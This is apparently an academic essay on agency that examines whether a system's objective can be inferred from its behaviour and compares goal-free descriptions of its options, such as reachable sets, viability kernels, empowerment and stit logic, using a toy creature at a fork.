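At least one objective fits any behaviour, but others fit it too. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work backwards from behaviour to a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. As *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* recounts, Russell (1998) and Ng and Russell (2000) noticed that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

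More plausible rewards have the same problem. If the fork creature goes Right, it may value staying alive, R1 in particular, or simply turning right. We can rule out some of these by moving the food to L3 and watching where the creature goes, but only if we know how well it chooses. Suppose it always starves, wherever we put the food. It may want to starve and choose well, or want to live and always choose the worst option. Both explanations predict the same choice in every arrangement of the fork, so no further experiment on the creature's choices can tell them apart.

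The two descriptions are about equally short, so preferring the simpler one does not settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann stated the general conclusion in the title of a 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. We need some assumption about rationality from elsewhere. For an animal, we might get one from evolution, since creatures that reliably chose the worst option would have left few descendants. That seems a good reason to prefer one reading, though it relies on something other than the creature's choices.

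### Relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, by which they mean a set of prior commitments about how to describe the system. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adjusts what it does in the light of them. They then argue that each of these depends on a choice:

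- **Boundary:** When a person uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action:** Whether a system originates its actions depends on which causal variables we put in the model.
- **Goal:** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and we need some further principle to dismiss that goal as meaningless.
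- **Adaptation:** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule counts.

These examples make a good case that we need to choose a frame, but it doesn't follow that the choice is arbitrary, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* describes it. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and they offer neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. A train's speed is relative to a frame, but it is still a fact that the train is moving relative to the platform. Physicists also have exact rules for converting between frames, and nobody seems to have comparable rules for agency. A more modest conclusion is that a claim about a system's agency is incomplete without a stated frame.

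Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their arguments is about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only cheese it can eat now. If two goals differ only by an added condition, both fit the behaviour as long as that condition holds. We can test some conditions, for example by swapping the cheese, but there is always another to test.

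They also doubt that looking inside the system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks of sorting points into groups, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which they think is because many different sets of weights can serve the same task. They acknowledge that their choice of classifier may explain this result. A network that sorts points is also a poor substitute for a mouse looking for food.

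The argument about fineness seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. A ruler marked in millimetres can show that one table is longer than another, even though it can't measure either to the nearest atom. Similarly, if a mouse crosses one maze after another to reach cheese, and we assume that it chooses reasonably well, we can rule out that it wants to avoid cheese, though we may never learn exactly which cheese-related goal it has.

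### The shorter description

Dennett's reply to worries of this kind begins with two ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the system's make-up. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern is really present in some data if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list.

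The constructed utility function fails this test because it makes the description longer. We have to write out the whole policy and then add an instruction to maximise the function. "She wants the car to face outward", by contrast, covers many manoeuvres in a few words. Whether an objective shortens the description is a fact about the behaviour, at least once we have chosen a language for the descriptions, how finely to record the behaviour, and how many errors to tolerate.

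This doesn't guarantee that only one objective passes. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that on Dennett's view several readings can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Researchers who study "as-if" agency, the mathematics of treating systems as though they were agents, agree. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are in general many ways to interpret a given system as an agent, and it questions whether we can in principle sort agents from non-agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), argues that the study of agency should include thermostats even if sceptics are right that they lack something important. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) narrows the possible interpretations by requiring that the system's internal state encode beliefs and that the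 system update them by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. But it acknowledges that each of its modelling choices probably has alternatives that lead to other notions of an agent.

Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned the idea of a better explanation into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They compare two kinds of description. A device responds to its inputs by a rule, while an agent tries to maximise a utility function and sometimes slips. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

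P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average over all the devices. They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only goals they allowed were to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the result favoured an agent by about 900 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the result favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still came out as an agent. One that moved at random for 100 steps came out as a device, with a probability of 0.92.

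These results depend heavily on which goals the observer considers and whether the observer allows them to change. Running in circles looks like the work of a device partly because "run in circles" was not on the list of goals. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The reported likelihoods favour an agent by hundreds of trillions to one if the model lets agents change their goals, but favour a device by about a trillion to one if it doesn't.

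Considering every computable goal and every computable device, and giving more weight to those with shorter programs, might avoid such choices, but it limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent description. A single program that works out the best action for any goal can turn every agent into a device, so the goal description can never be shorter than the device description by more than the length of that program, however long the behaviour goes on. Penalising computing time as well prevents this, but it may penalise devices so much that everything looks like an agent. *Agents and Devices* suggests compensating by, for example, counting the length of a goal twice. That may work, but it is hard to see why the factor should be two.

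### The better prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They first build a set of model policies for the goal. For each level of success that is possible on average, they take the policy that is as random as it can be while achieving that level. These policies therefore assume as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of competence. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

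MEG = max over p of E[ Σ ( log p(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here p ranges over the model policies, n is the number of actions available at each decision, the sum runs over the decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time and away from it 20 per cent of the time. The best model policy does the same, and its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50 in natural logarithms. A coin toss scores log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19, while a mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69. Doubling every utility or reversing its sign doesn't change the result, so a mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69. The measure therefore can't settle which objective to attribute to the creature that always does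 the worst thing.

MacDermott and colleagues recognise that the triviality argument would ruin the measure if utility could depend on the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy would then get the highest possible score. They avoid this by letting the experimenter choose which variables the utility depends on, such as where the mouse ends up. But this safeguard fails when the actions can be inferred from the outcomes. At the fork, each of the creature's four possible routes ends in a different position, so a utility function over final positions can still favour any one route.

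The fork also shows how much the score depends on the available options. A creature that always goes to L2 picks one of two directions and then one of three ends, so it scores log 2 + log 3, or about 1.79, for the goal of reaching L2. A creature that always goes to R1 makes only one choice that matters, so it scores log 2, or about 0.69, for the goal of reaching R1. The scores differ because a larger decision problem offers more opportunity to see evidence of a goal, as MacDermott and colleagues explain, and not because the starving creature wants its end more.

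In one of their experiments, they widened the target in a small grid from one square to as many as four and measured policies that were optimal for each target. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because more policies do well when the target is large. When they instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The policies headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted them better than the true goal did. This is the problem of fineness again, because here a narrower goal scores higher than the one for which the policies were optimal.

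To calculate the score, we first have to decide which variables count as decisions, what the options are at each decision, and what the utility may depend on. We also need to be able to run other policies in the same environment. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score may therefore mean only that we looked at the wrong variables.

### Changing what the actions do

Suppose a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It is optimal for stopping the water, and someone who assumed that it was trying to stop the water would predict its behaviour perfectly. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this case against the compression approach, which considers only what a system actually does. They propose instead that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it wouldn't adapt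 if we widened the pipe.

They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chooses, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses the right-hand square gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to the left, its choice depends on the consequences. She can also change the ice so that the mouse usually slips to the opposite side, and then it should aim away from the cheese.

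This method can separate an end from a means. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of finding cheese independent of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The method also handles the twitching robot without any measure of simplicity, because the robot would keep twitching whatever its twitches did to the world.

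A thermostat is harder to classify. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat doesn't adapt, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. *E. coli* may well be similar. A single cell will probably keep swimming towards an attractant it can't eat, while a population might evolve not to. In a blog post, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues compare a person who puts on a coat when it gets cold with a species that evolves warmer fur. To classify a system, we therefore have to specify how long it has to adapt and whether its makers or ancestors count as part of it.

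We also have to choose which variables to include in the model. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label the mouse's position as what the mouse values. The procedure also still relies partly on an assumption about rationality. Kenton and colleagues prove that it gives the right answer only under certain assumptions, one of which is that agents choose optimally after every change the experimenter makes. A mouse that learns too slowly might therefore look like a rock. The creature that always does the worst thing would adapt too, so the test could show that it responds to food but not whether it wants the food or wants to avoid it.

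### What follows from cheap fitting

The triviality argument points out that a utility function can be fitted to any system's behavior, but this doesn't show that no system has an objective. Similarly, we can draw a smooth curve through any finite set of observed positions, and astronomers don't conclude from this that planets have no orbits. If fitting a utility function is enough for having an objective, then everything has one, including a rock. If something more is needed, the argument doesn't settle which systems have one.

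The triviality argument does rule out defining an agent as anything that maximises a utility function. A pursuit account has to add a condition, such as that the objective shortens the description, that the system would adapt, or that an inner state represents the goal. Okasha suggests a condition of the last kind. The triviality argument doesn't rule this out, because it is about behaviour, and two systems that behave alike can differ inside. But an inner state may not fully determine the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow, so its goal depends partly on what is in its environment.

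Whether there is a fact about which objective a system has therefore depends on the system and on how precisely we ask. If moving the exit would change how the driver parks, it is a fact that she cares about leaving easily, even if no test could settle whether she wants an easy exit or a quick one. For the thermostat, the answer depends on whether we include its designers.

These ways of testing for an objective also rely on facts about alternatives. MacDermott and colleagues need to know how many actions the mouse could have taken, and Kenton and colleagues need to know what it would do if its actions had other effects. To show by these methods that a system has an objective, one must first describe what else it could have done.

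## How can the paths open to a bounded system be described without naming a goal?

Control theory, information theory and logic give us at least four ways to describe what a system could do without mentioning an objective. We can work out each one by hand for the creature at the fork.

### Where the creature can get to

The simplest description is the reachable set, which contains all the states a system can get to from a given state within a given number of steps and a given budget. To find it, we start with that state, add every state the system can get to in one move within the budget, and do the same from each of those until the steps or the budget run out.

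With one unit of energy, the creature at Start can reach only Left or Right, and with two it can end at L1, L2, L3 or R1. A third unit would not let it reach anywhere new, because by then the layout limits it rather than the budget. The barren ends lead nowhere, and a creature at R1 can only stay there.

The reachable set of a parking car contains every position and angle the car can reach with, say, one change between forward and reverse, whether or not the car ends up in the bay. Unlike Shavit's clearances, this set doesn't depend on a goal set.

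A reachable set leaves out how many ways lead to each state. If a second path led from Right to L2, the creature would have five paths but still only four ends. The set also leaves out how reliably the system can reach each state. *Agency — a derivation*, a personal blog post, faces this problem when it tries to measure a commuter's agency. Counting the roads out of her current junction treats a road to a dead end as equal to a road to a motorway. Counting whole routes includes what lies beyond the next junction, but it treats ten miles of gravel, with an even chance of a flat tyre on every block, as equal to ten miles of good road. Weighting each route by its chance of success corrects this, but the author objects that the result still measures where she is likely to end up rather than her power to reach, for example, a remote cabin at the end of the gravel. The post therefore goes on to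 count the goals she can achieve.

This doesn't require an objective. We can count the places that some sequence of turns would reliably take her to without assuming that she wants to go to any of them.

### Where it can last

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory. *Overview and Organization* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) presents it as a set of methods for studying how complex systems adapt to constraints under uncertainty, in fields from biological evolution to economics. The theory's central object is the viability kernel, the set of states from which a system can stay within stated limits indefinitely.

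For the fork, suppose the only limit is that the creature must never run out of moves. (Somebody has to choose the limits, and it is debatable whether doing so brings an objective back in.) A state now consists of a place and an amount of energy. If the creature may begin with either one or two units, it has ten possible states: Start with two units or one, Left with one or none, Right with one or none, the three barren ends, and the refuge. We find the kernel by deleting states from this list:

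1. Delete every state with no move at all. These are L1, L2 and L3, which lead nowhere, and Left and Right with no energy.
2. Delete every state whose moves all lead to deleted states. Left with one unit leads only to the barren ends, and Start with one unit leads only to Left or Right with none.
3. Look for more states to delete. There are none, because Start with two units leads to Right with one, Right with one leads to the refuge, and the refuge leads to itself.

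The kernel therefore consists of Start with two units, Right with one, and the refuge. In symbols, if K₀ is the full list, each round computes

Kₙ₊₁ = the states in Kₙ from which some available move leads to a state in Kₙ

and we stop when a round changes nothing. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) gives a name to the intermediate lists too. A viability kernel until time k contains the states from which the system can stay within its limits up to that time. Left with one unit survives the first round because the creature still has a move there, and it goes in the second because that move is its last.

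The kernel can therefore exclude a state in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) gives the example of a lake that must not become overloaded with nutrients, while the farming that affects it must remain sustainable. From any state in the kernel, there is some way of managing the lake that keeps it in the kernel. From a state outside, even the most severe control cannot prevent one of the limits from eventually being broken. This can be true while the lake and the farms are both still in good condition.

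A system in the kernel can last, but it won't necessarily do so. The creature at Start, for example, is in the kernel but may still go Left. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* treats choosing suitable controls at each step as a further problem, to be solved once the kernel is known.

A kernel is also far from enough to make something an agent. *Viability and Capturability* (Aubin et al., 2011) uses the kernel algorithm to compute Julia sets, a family of fractals. One applies a formula repeatedly to each starting point and checks whether the point stays within bounds. Some points do last, but nobody would call them agents, because the formula gives them nothing to choose between.

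The calculation is less exact for larger systems than for the fork. When quantities vary continuously, programs usually divide them into a grid. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) explains that a standard grid algorithm approaches the kernel from outside, so its answer generally includes some points outside the kernel, though fewer as the grid gets finer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that such methods can therefore classify unsafe states as safe.

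### How much difference its moves can make

Imagine that someone steers the creature in order to send a message to a friend, who sees only where it ends up. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that the creature's moves could carry in this way. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They treat the system's actions as the signal that goes into a communication channel and its later sensor reading as the signal that comes out. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

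Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

Here a is a sequence of actions, s is the sensor reading at the end, and p(s|a) is the probability of that reading after those actions. The mutual information I is how much one can learn about the actions from the reading, on average. It depends on how often the system takes each sequence, so we choose the frequencies p(a) that maximize it.

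If moves never go wrong and the system can bring about N distinguishable readings, its empowerment is log₂ N bits. From Start, the creature can reach four ends in two moves, so its two-move empowerment is 2 bits if it can tell the ends apart. Its one-move empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, at Left and zero at Right, where it has only one move.

These numbers don't depend on what the creature does. To send the full 2 bits, it would have to visit all four ends equally often, which means going Left three times out of four. A creature that tossed a fair coin at Start and then chose evenly among the barren ends would send only about 1.79 bits, and one that always went Right would send none. All three creatures have an empowerment of 2 bits at Start. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) describe this in *Keep Your Options Open* as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell"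 that remains. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes a similar point about a related version of the measure. The frequencies that achieve the maximum are used to score the state, not to predict what the person will do, and no goal appears in the definition.

Empowerment also accounts for reliability, which a reachable set leaves out. Suppose the ground at Start is icy. The creature goes the way it aims only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the other side, so its empowerment over that move falls from 1 bit to about 0.19. If it slips half the time, its empowerment is zero because its aim makes no difference, though it can still end up on either side. Empowerment therefore distinguishes a creature whose aim makes a difference from the marble on a forked track, which has no actions that could affect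 where it ends up.

A system's empowerment depends on what it can sense, because Klyubin and colleagues count only differences that the system itself can perceive. In their example, turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the same page open, but a person who feels her hands move can tell the difference. A surgeon might see that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if he never perceives any result.

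In their first experiment, an agent on an endless square grid can stay where it is or step to one of four neighbouring squares, so in four steps it can reach 41 squares wherever it starts. A source on the grid gives off a signal that weakens with distance, and the agent's sensor shows which of up to 20 nearby points has the strongest signal. The experiment used an evolutionary search to find the sensor that gave the most empowerment over four steps. When the agent started ten squares from the source, the best sensor gave 4.32 bits, the most that 20 readings can carry. When it started 20 squares across and 20 squares up from the source, the best sensor gave only 2.81 bits. The agent could reach the same number of squares from both places, but further out it could perceive less of the difference its steps made.

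The same thing can happen at the fork if the creature can sense only whether food is present, because the barren ends then all look alike to it. Its empowerment over two moves from Start is 1 bit, and at Left it is zero. So whether Left gives the creature more control than Right depends on whether it can tell L1 from L2.

The choice of sensor could reintroduce an objective. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the sensor as selecting the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. Choosing the sensor this way requires knowing what the agent seeks to control before calculating anything. Klyubin and colleagues avoid this by starting from the sensors the agent has.

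The number of moves we look ahead also matters. If a starved creature senses nothing, looking two moves ahead removes Left's advantage without giving Right one. Every two-move path from Left ends in the same blank reading, so the creature's empowerment there is zero. It is also zero from Right, where the creature can only go to the refuge and stay.

Bounded systems also need energy to exert control. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accounts for this by proposing to measure empowerment per joule. Bounded systems have limited information too. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. A creature at Left that believed only one path led on would have 1.58 bits of objective empowerment and zero bits of subjective empowerment.

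### What its choices guarantee

Nuel Belnap, with Michael Perloff, Ming Xu and others, developed the logic of "seeing to it that", or stit, which describes agency by what an agent's choices guarantee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009), stit represents time as a tree of moments that branches only towards the future. A history is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, the agent's available choices divide the histories through that moment into non-overlapping groups called choice cells. An agent usually cannot select a single history, but by choosing a cell it rules out all the histories in the others.

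In the deliberative version of this logic, an agent sees to it that something is the case if two conditions hold:

- **Positive condition:** It is the case in every history in the cell the agent chooses.
- **Negative condition:** It fails to be the case in at least one history through that moment.

A version named after Brian Chellas requires only the positive condition.

Four histories run through Start. Going Left is a cell that contains the three histories ending at L1, L2 and L3, and going Right is a cell that contains only the history ending at R1. If the creature goes Right, it sees to it that it survives, because it survives in every history in that cell and starves in some histories outside it. If it goes Left, it sees to it that it starves, whether or not it knows it will. But going Left doesn't yet see to it that the creature ends up at L2, because the cell also contains histories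 that end at L1 and L3, and the creature can see to that only at Left.

The two versions differ at Right. The creature has one cell with one history in it, and it survives in that history, so Chellas's condition holds. The negative condition fails because the creature starves in no history through that moment. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) calls something historically necessary when it holds in every history through a moment. The creature's survival is historically necessary from Right onwards, so in the deliberative sense the creature stops seeing to its survival once it has made the choice that secures it. The deliberative version seems closer to the ordinary meaning, because under Chellas's version an agent also sees to it that two and two make four.

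Stit is stricter than empowerment. If the creature might slip on the ice at Start, aiming Right no longer guarantees anything about where it goes. Its aim can still carry about 0.19 bits over that move, so it has some influence, but it can't see to it that it goes Right. Other agents have the same effect as ice. In the blog post about commuters, a driver may be able to get to the last free space at her destination, but if another driver could take it first, she does not see to it that she parks there.

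This logic suits an availability account because it usually has no separate category of actions. A cell, which is a set of paths, stands for the action. The logic can therefore count some behaviour as agency that is awkward for pursuit accounts. For example, the man who unknowingly alerts a burglar by switching on the light sees to it that the burglar is alerted if switching it on guaranteed this and leaving it off would not have. O'Shaughnessy's idle tongue movement can also qualify if the person could have kept her tongue still at that moment. A hiccup doesn't qualify, because it leaves her no other cell to choose. However, the logic can't establish that she had a choice about her tongue. Whoever builds the model has to decide at the start that the tongue movement gets two cells and the hiccup one.

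### More options or a longer life

The table shows that the descriptions differ on the creature's position. It assumes that the ground is solid and that the creature can tell all the ends apart.

| | Start, two units | Left, one unit | Right, one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends within reach | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| In the viability kernel? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Empowerment over the next move | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
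| Can it see to its survival, in the deliberative sense? | Yes, by going Right | No | No, because survival is already settled |

Left offers the creature more options, but only Right lets it last. Both measurements are correct, and they describe different features of the layout, so availability is not a single quantity.

The two features often go together. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that for a bacterium that feeds on sugar, a higher concentration means longer survival and so more chances to move somewhere promising. If the refuge at the fork had opened onto several more places with food, Right would have been better in both respects. But one feature can occur without the other, and this creature would starve if it always moved to wherever its next move offered the most options.

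To combine the measurements into one score, we would have to decide how many bits an indefinite future is worth, and the layout of the fork doesn't determine that number. We could instead put lasting first and count only options that stay within the kernel, but the creature at Start has only one such move, so it would have no alternatives to count. Anyone who defends an availability account therefore still has to say which features of the layout matter.

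### An agent in a ring-world

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), a preprint by an independent author, tries to answer this question by requiring several features at once. To throw a stone is to make a reliable difference to the world outside, so the thrower must have at least two possible actions that would lead to measurably different futures. Tsiokos calls this difference-making "agency" and holds that it is not primarily about goals, intentions or preferences. He distinguishes it from agenthood, which is existing and lasting as a thing that has actions at all.

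He tests the idea in a simulated world small enough to calculate exactly. An object sits at some position on a ring and can move left, move right or repair itself. It has a budget, and it can take an action only if the budget covers the cost. An internal part can become damaged at random, and repair fixes it. The object also goes through a cycle of two phases, which can change how far a move takes it. Tsiokos then applies three measures:

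- **Viability:** He counts the states in the viability kernel, usually with the limit that the budget must not fall below one unit. He uses a strict version of the kernel, in which every possible outcome of a move must stay inside, however unlikely it is.
- **Feasible empowerment:** He calculates how much information the object's moves could carry to its later position on the ring, counting only sequences that the starting budget can pay for.
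- **Packaging defect:** He describes the object roughly, by position, budget and phase, leaving out the damage. For each rough description he finds the most likely one a set number of steps later, and then repeats the process from there. The defect is the share of descriptions for which the second answer differs from the first, so a low defect means that the descriptions settle down.

In his definition, an agent has a low packaging defect, a kernel with at least one state, and positive empowerment within that kernel. The definition does not include an objective.

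When the phase affects how far a move goes, moving right and then left can take the object somewhere different from moving left and then right. Over a single move, the median empowerment is about 1.05 bits whether this effect is on or off. Over two moves, it is 1.66 bits with the effect on and 1.12 with it off, although the kernel has 64 states in both cases. So two systems can have equal control over their next step and be equally able to last, but differ in what they can do with a short plan.

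Tsiokos also gave the object a skill level, with higher skill reducing random slipping. As skill rose from its lowest to its highest level, median empowerment over two moves rose from 0.73 to 1.34 bits. This is expected, because less slipping makes a channel more reliable, as it did on the ice. Tsiokos set the skill levels himself, and the simulation included no learning. The result shows that the measure responds sensibly to skill, but it isn't independent evidence that the measure captures agency.

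Tsiokos also varied how often damage occurred and how many resources repair required, this time counting a state as safe only if it was also undamaged. When damage was frequent and repair required many resources, the kernel became empty and empowerment fell to zero at the same boundary. But he had defined empowerment as zero whenever the kernel is empty, so empowerment had to fall to zero there.

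The packaging defect is the least convincing of the three measures. In one comparison over two steps, it was 1 for an object that only moved right and 0 for one that repaired itself whenever necessary. Tsiokos concludes that being a stable object depends on maintenance. But the rough descriptions include position, so an object that keeps moving steadily can score badly without falling apart. In a separate set of trials, removing repair left no viable states but lowered the defect from 0.33 to 0, possibly because an object that has run out of energy no longer changes.

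Tsiokos's conditions raise a further difficulty when applied to the fork. The kernel is not empty, and the creature's empowerment over the next move is 1 bit at Start and zero at Right and the refuge. Tsiokos reports the median over the kernel, which is zero here, so by that standard the creature is not an agent, even though at Start it can either live or starve. If we consider only Start, it is an agent, but it stops being one as soon as it is safe. It also has that one bit only because it can leave the kernel, since his measure excludes moves that use too many resources but not moves that lead to starvation.

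His treatment of energy is also too simple for the fork. Going Right, continuing to the refuge and staying there for one move uses three units of energy. The creature starts with two, so the budget rule excludes this path, even though food at the refuge supplies the energy for the third move. Tsiokos acknowledges that the rule can be inaccurate where energy renews. The strict version of the kernel also has a drawback, because even a one-in-a-million chance of slipping Left at Start would remove Start from the kernel.

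He acknowledges that the simulation doesn't establish anything about goals, consciousness or real organisms, and he doesn't present empowerment as the only possible measure of agency. He also accepts that an agent with high empowerment can be aimless and that a system with low empowerment can be highly goal-directed. This supports treating difference-making and goal pursuit as separate properties, but it doesn't show that difference-making is enough for agency.

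Tsiokos includes two control cases to guard against finding agency where there is none. In the first, the system changes over time but has only one possible action, so its empowerment is zero however far ahead we look, which excludes the marble. In the second, an outside schedule determines what happens next and the system's own actions have no effect. Empowerment is zero if we correctly treat the schedule as part of the surroundings, but the same calculation gives 1 bit of apparent choice if we mistake the schedule for the system's action.

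The calculation can't reveal this mistake, because it takes the list of actions as given. Tsiokos says he assumes the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and the system's possible actions, rather than discovering them. The results also depend on which outcomes he measures and how far ahead he looks. Abel and colleagues made a similar point about goals when they argued that agency is relative to a frame. Describing paths instead of goals does not remove the problem, because we still have to decide which changes around a system are its own doing before we can count what it could do.

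## In what sense is a path open to a system that will never take it?

We gave the creature at the fork four paths by assuming that it could go Left or Right from Start, and from Left to any of three ends. Now suppose that the creature is deterministic, meaning that its exact state and that of its surroundings together fix what it does next. Suppose also that its nerves are in a state that will send it Right. If we hold both states constant, it can't take three of the four paths. The reachable set after two moves contains only R1, the empowerment at Start falls from 2 bits to zero, and stit's tree of histories has a single branch. A chess player has twenty legal opening moves, but if she is deterministic, only one is compatible with the present state of her brain and her surroundings.

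The paths a creature doesn't take count as open only if we let something vary that is in fact settled, such as the state of its nerves. Which paths are open therefore depends on what we hold fixed, so an availability account needs a reason for holding some things fixed and not others.

### Possible relative to which facts?

Lewis's *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) treats all talk about what someone can do as relative in this way. On his account, something can happen if it is "compossible" with certain facts, meaning that it could be true together with them, and the context determines which facts count. An ape can't speak Finnish because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis can speak it relative to the facts about his own larynx and nervous system, but not relative to a larger set of facts that includes his lack of training. In linguistics, Kratzer's *What 'must' and 'can' must and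 can mean* (1977) also defines "can" by compatibility. *Modality and Language* describes her later analysis, in which such words also depend on an ordering of the possibilities. This lets a speaker set aside possibilities that fit the facts but are too far-fetched to count.

Compatibility has to mean more than the absence of a contradiction. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, points out that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learnt it. It would be astonishing if an untrained person suddenly spoke it, but not contradictory. A natural repair is to include laws, or at least regularities about how people learn, among the facts we hold fixed. The calculations at the fork already include such rules, for example that each move uses one unit of energy.

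Lewis uses his account to answer fatalists, who argue that nobody can do anything except what they actually do. A fatalist might say that Lewis can't vote Republican in 1976 because it was already true in 1548 that he wouldn't. Lewis replies that this is a fact about the future, though it is phrased as one about the past, and that we ordinarily leave such facts out when we say what someone can do.

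Determinism is harder to answer in this way, because the state of the creature's nerves just before it moves is a fact about the present, so we need another reason to let it vary. One is that we often want to know how many paths the layout and the energy supply leave open, whatever the creature's nerves do, and the answer is four. A physiologist who wants to know how many paths the creature can take with its nerves in this state should answer one. Lewis's account explains why both answers are correct, but not which of them matters for agency.

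Wasserman (2026), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel: 50 Years Later*, agrees that "can" depends on context, but he thinks one sense of it is especially important to agents. When people deliberate, they treat only some things as genuine options. Wasserman has the option of walking across the room but not across the ocean, and we could blame him for breaking a promise to do the first but not the second. He discusses Kadri Vihvelin's argument that something is an option in this sense only if we would, or at least might, succeed if we tried.

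Lewis's time traveller shows how the two approaches differ. Tim goes back to 1920 to shoot his grandfather, who died in bed in 1957. Lewis says that Tim can do it relative to his good rifle, long practice and clear line of fire, but not relative to the fact that his grandfather survived. Vihvelin and Wasserman say that killing him is not an option for Tim in the ordinary sense, because Tim would fail whatever he tried. Wasserman is puzzled about what prevents Tim from succeeding, since Tim faces the same physical and psychological constraints as any other sniper. He suggests that part of being able to do something may be that doing it is compatible with one's own causal history. This condition rules out the killing, because Tim's history includes his grandfather's survival. But if we also hold the laws of nature fixed, it would rule out every path that a deterministic system does not take.

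### Which variable is the action?

In control theory, the modeller makes the choice of what to vary when writing the equations. A typical model has the form

next state = f(state, action)

where f describes how the system and its surroundings respond. This equation doesn't determine the action, so we can find the reachable set by trying every action on a list. We can then add the system's controller, which is a policy π that gives an action for each state:

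next state = f(state, π(state))

Now only one trajectory leads from each state. Both equations can be true of the same machine. The first allows more paths because it leaves the controller out.

Philosophers have proposed a similar account based on trying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls it the conditional analysis: someone has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Even a deterministic creature can go Left in this sense, if it would have done so had it tried.

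Keith Lehrer gives a counterexample in which he has a pathological aversion to a bowl of red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but the aversion makes him unable to choose to. He can take a sweet if we treat the movement of his hand as the action and let it vary, but not if we hold the aversion fixed and vary only what it allows him to choose. So even after we label something "the action", we still have to decide where in the chain from thought to muscle the variation starts.

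The conditional analysis also has trouble with a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, yet she surely has the ability to sink such putts. Romy Jaster proposes instead that a person has the ability to do something if she does it in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. The golfer passes this test despite one miss. But someone still has to specify which situations are relevant and how high the proportion must be.

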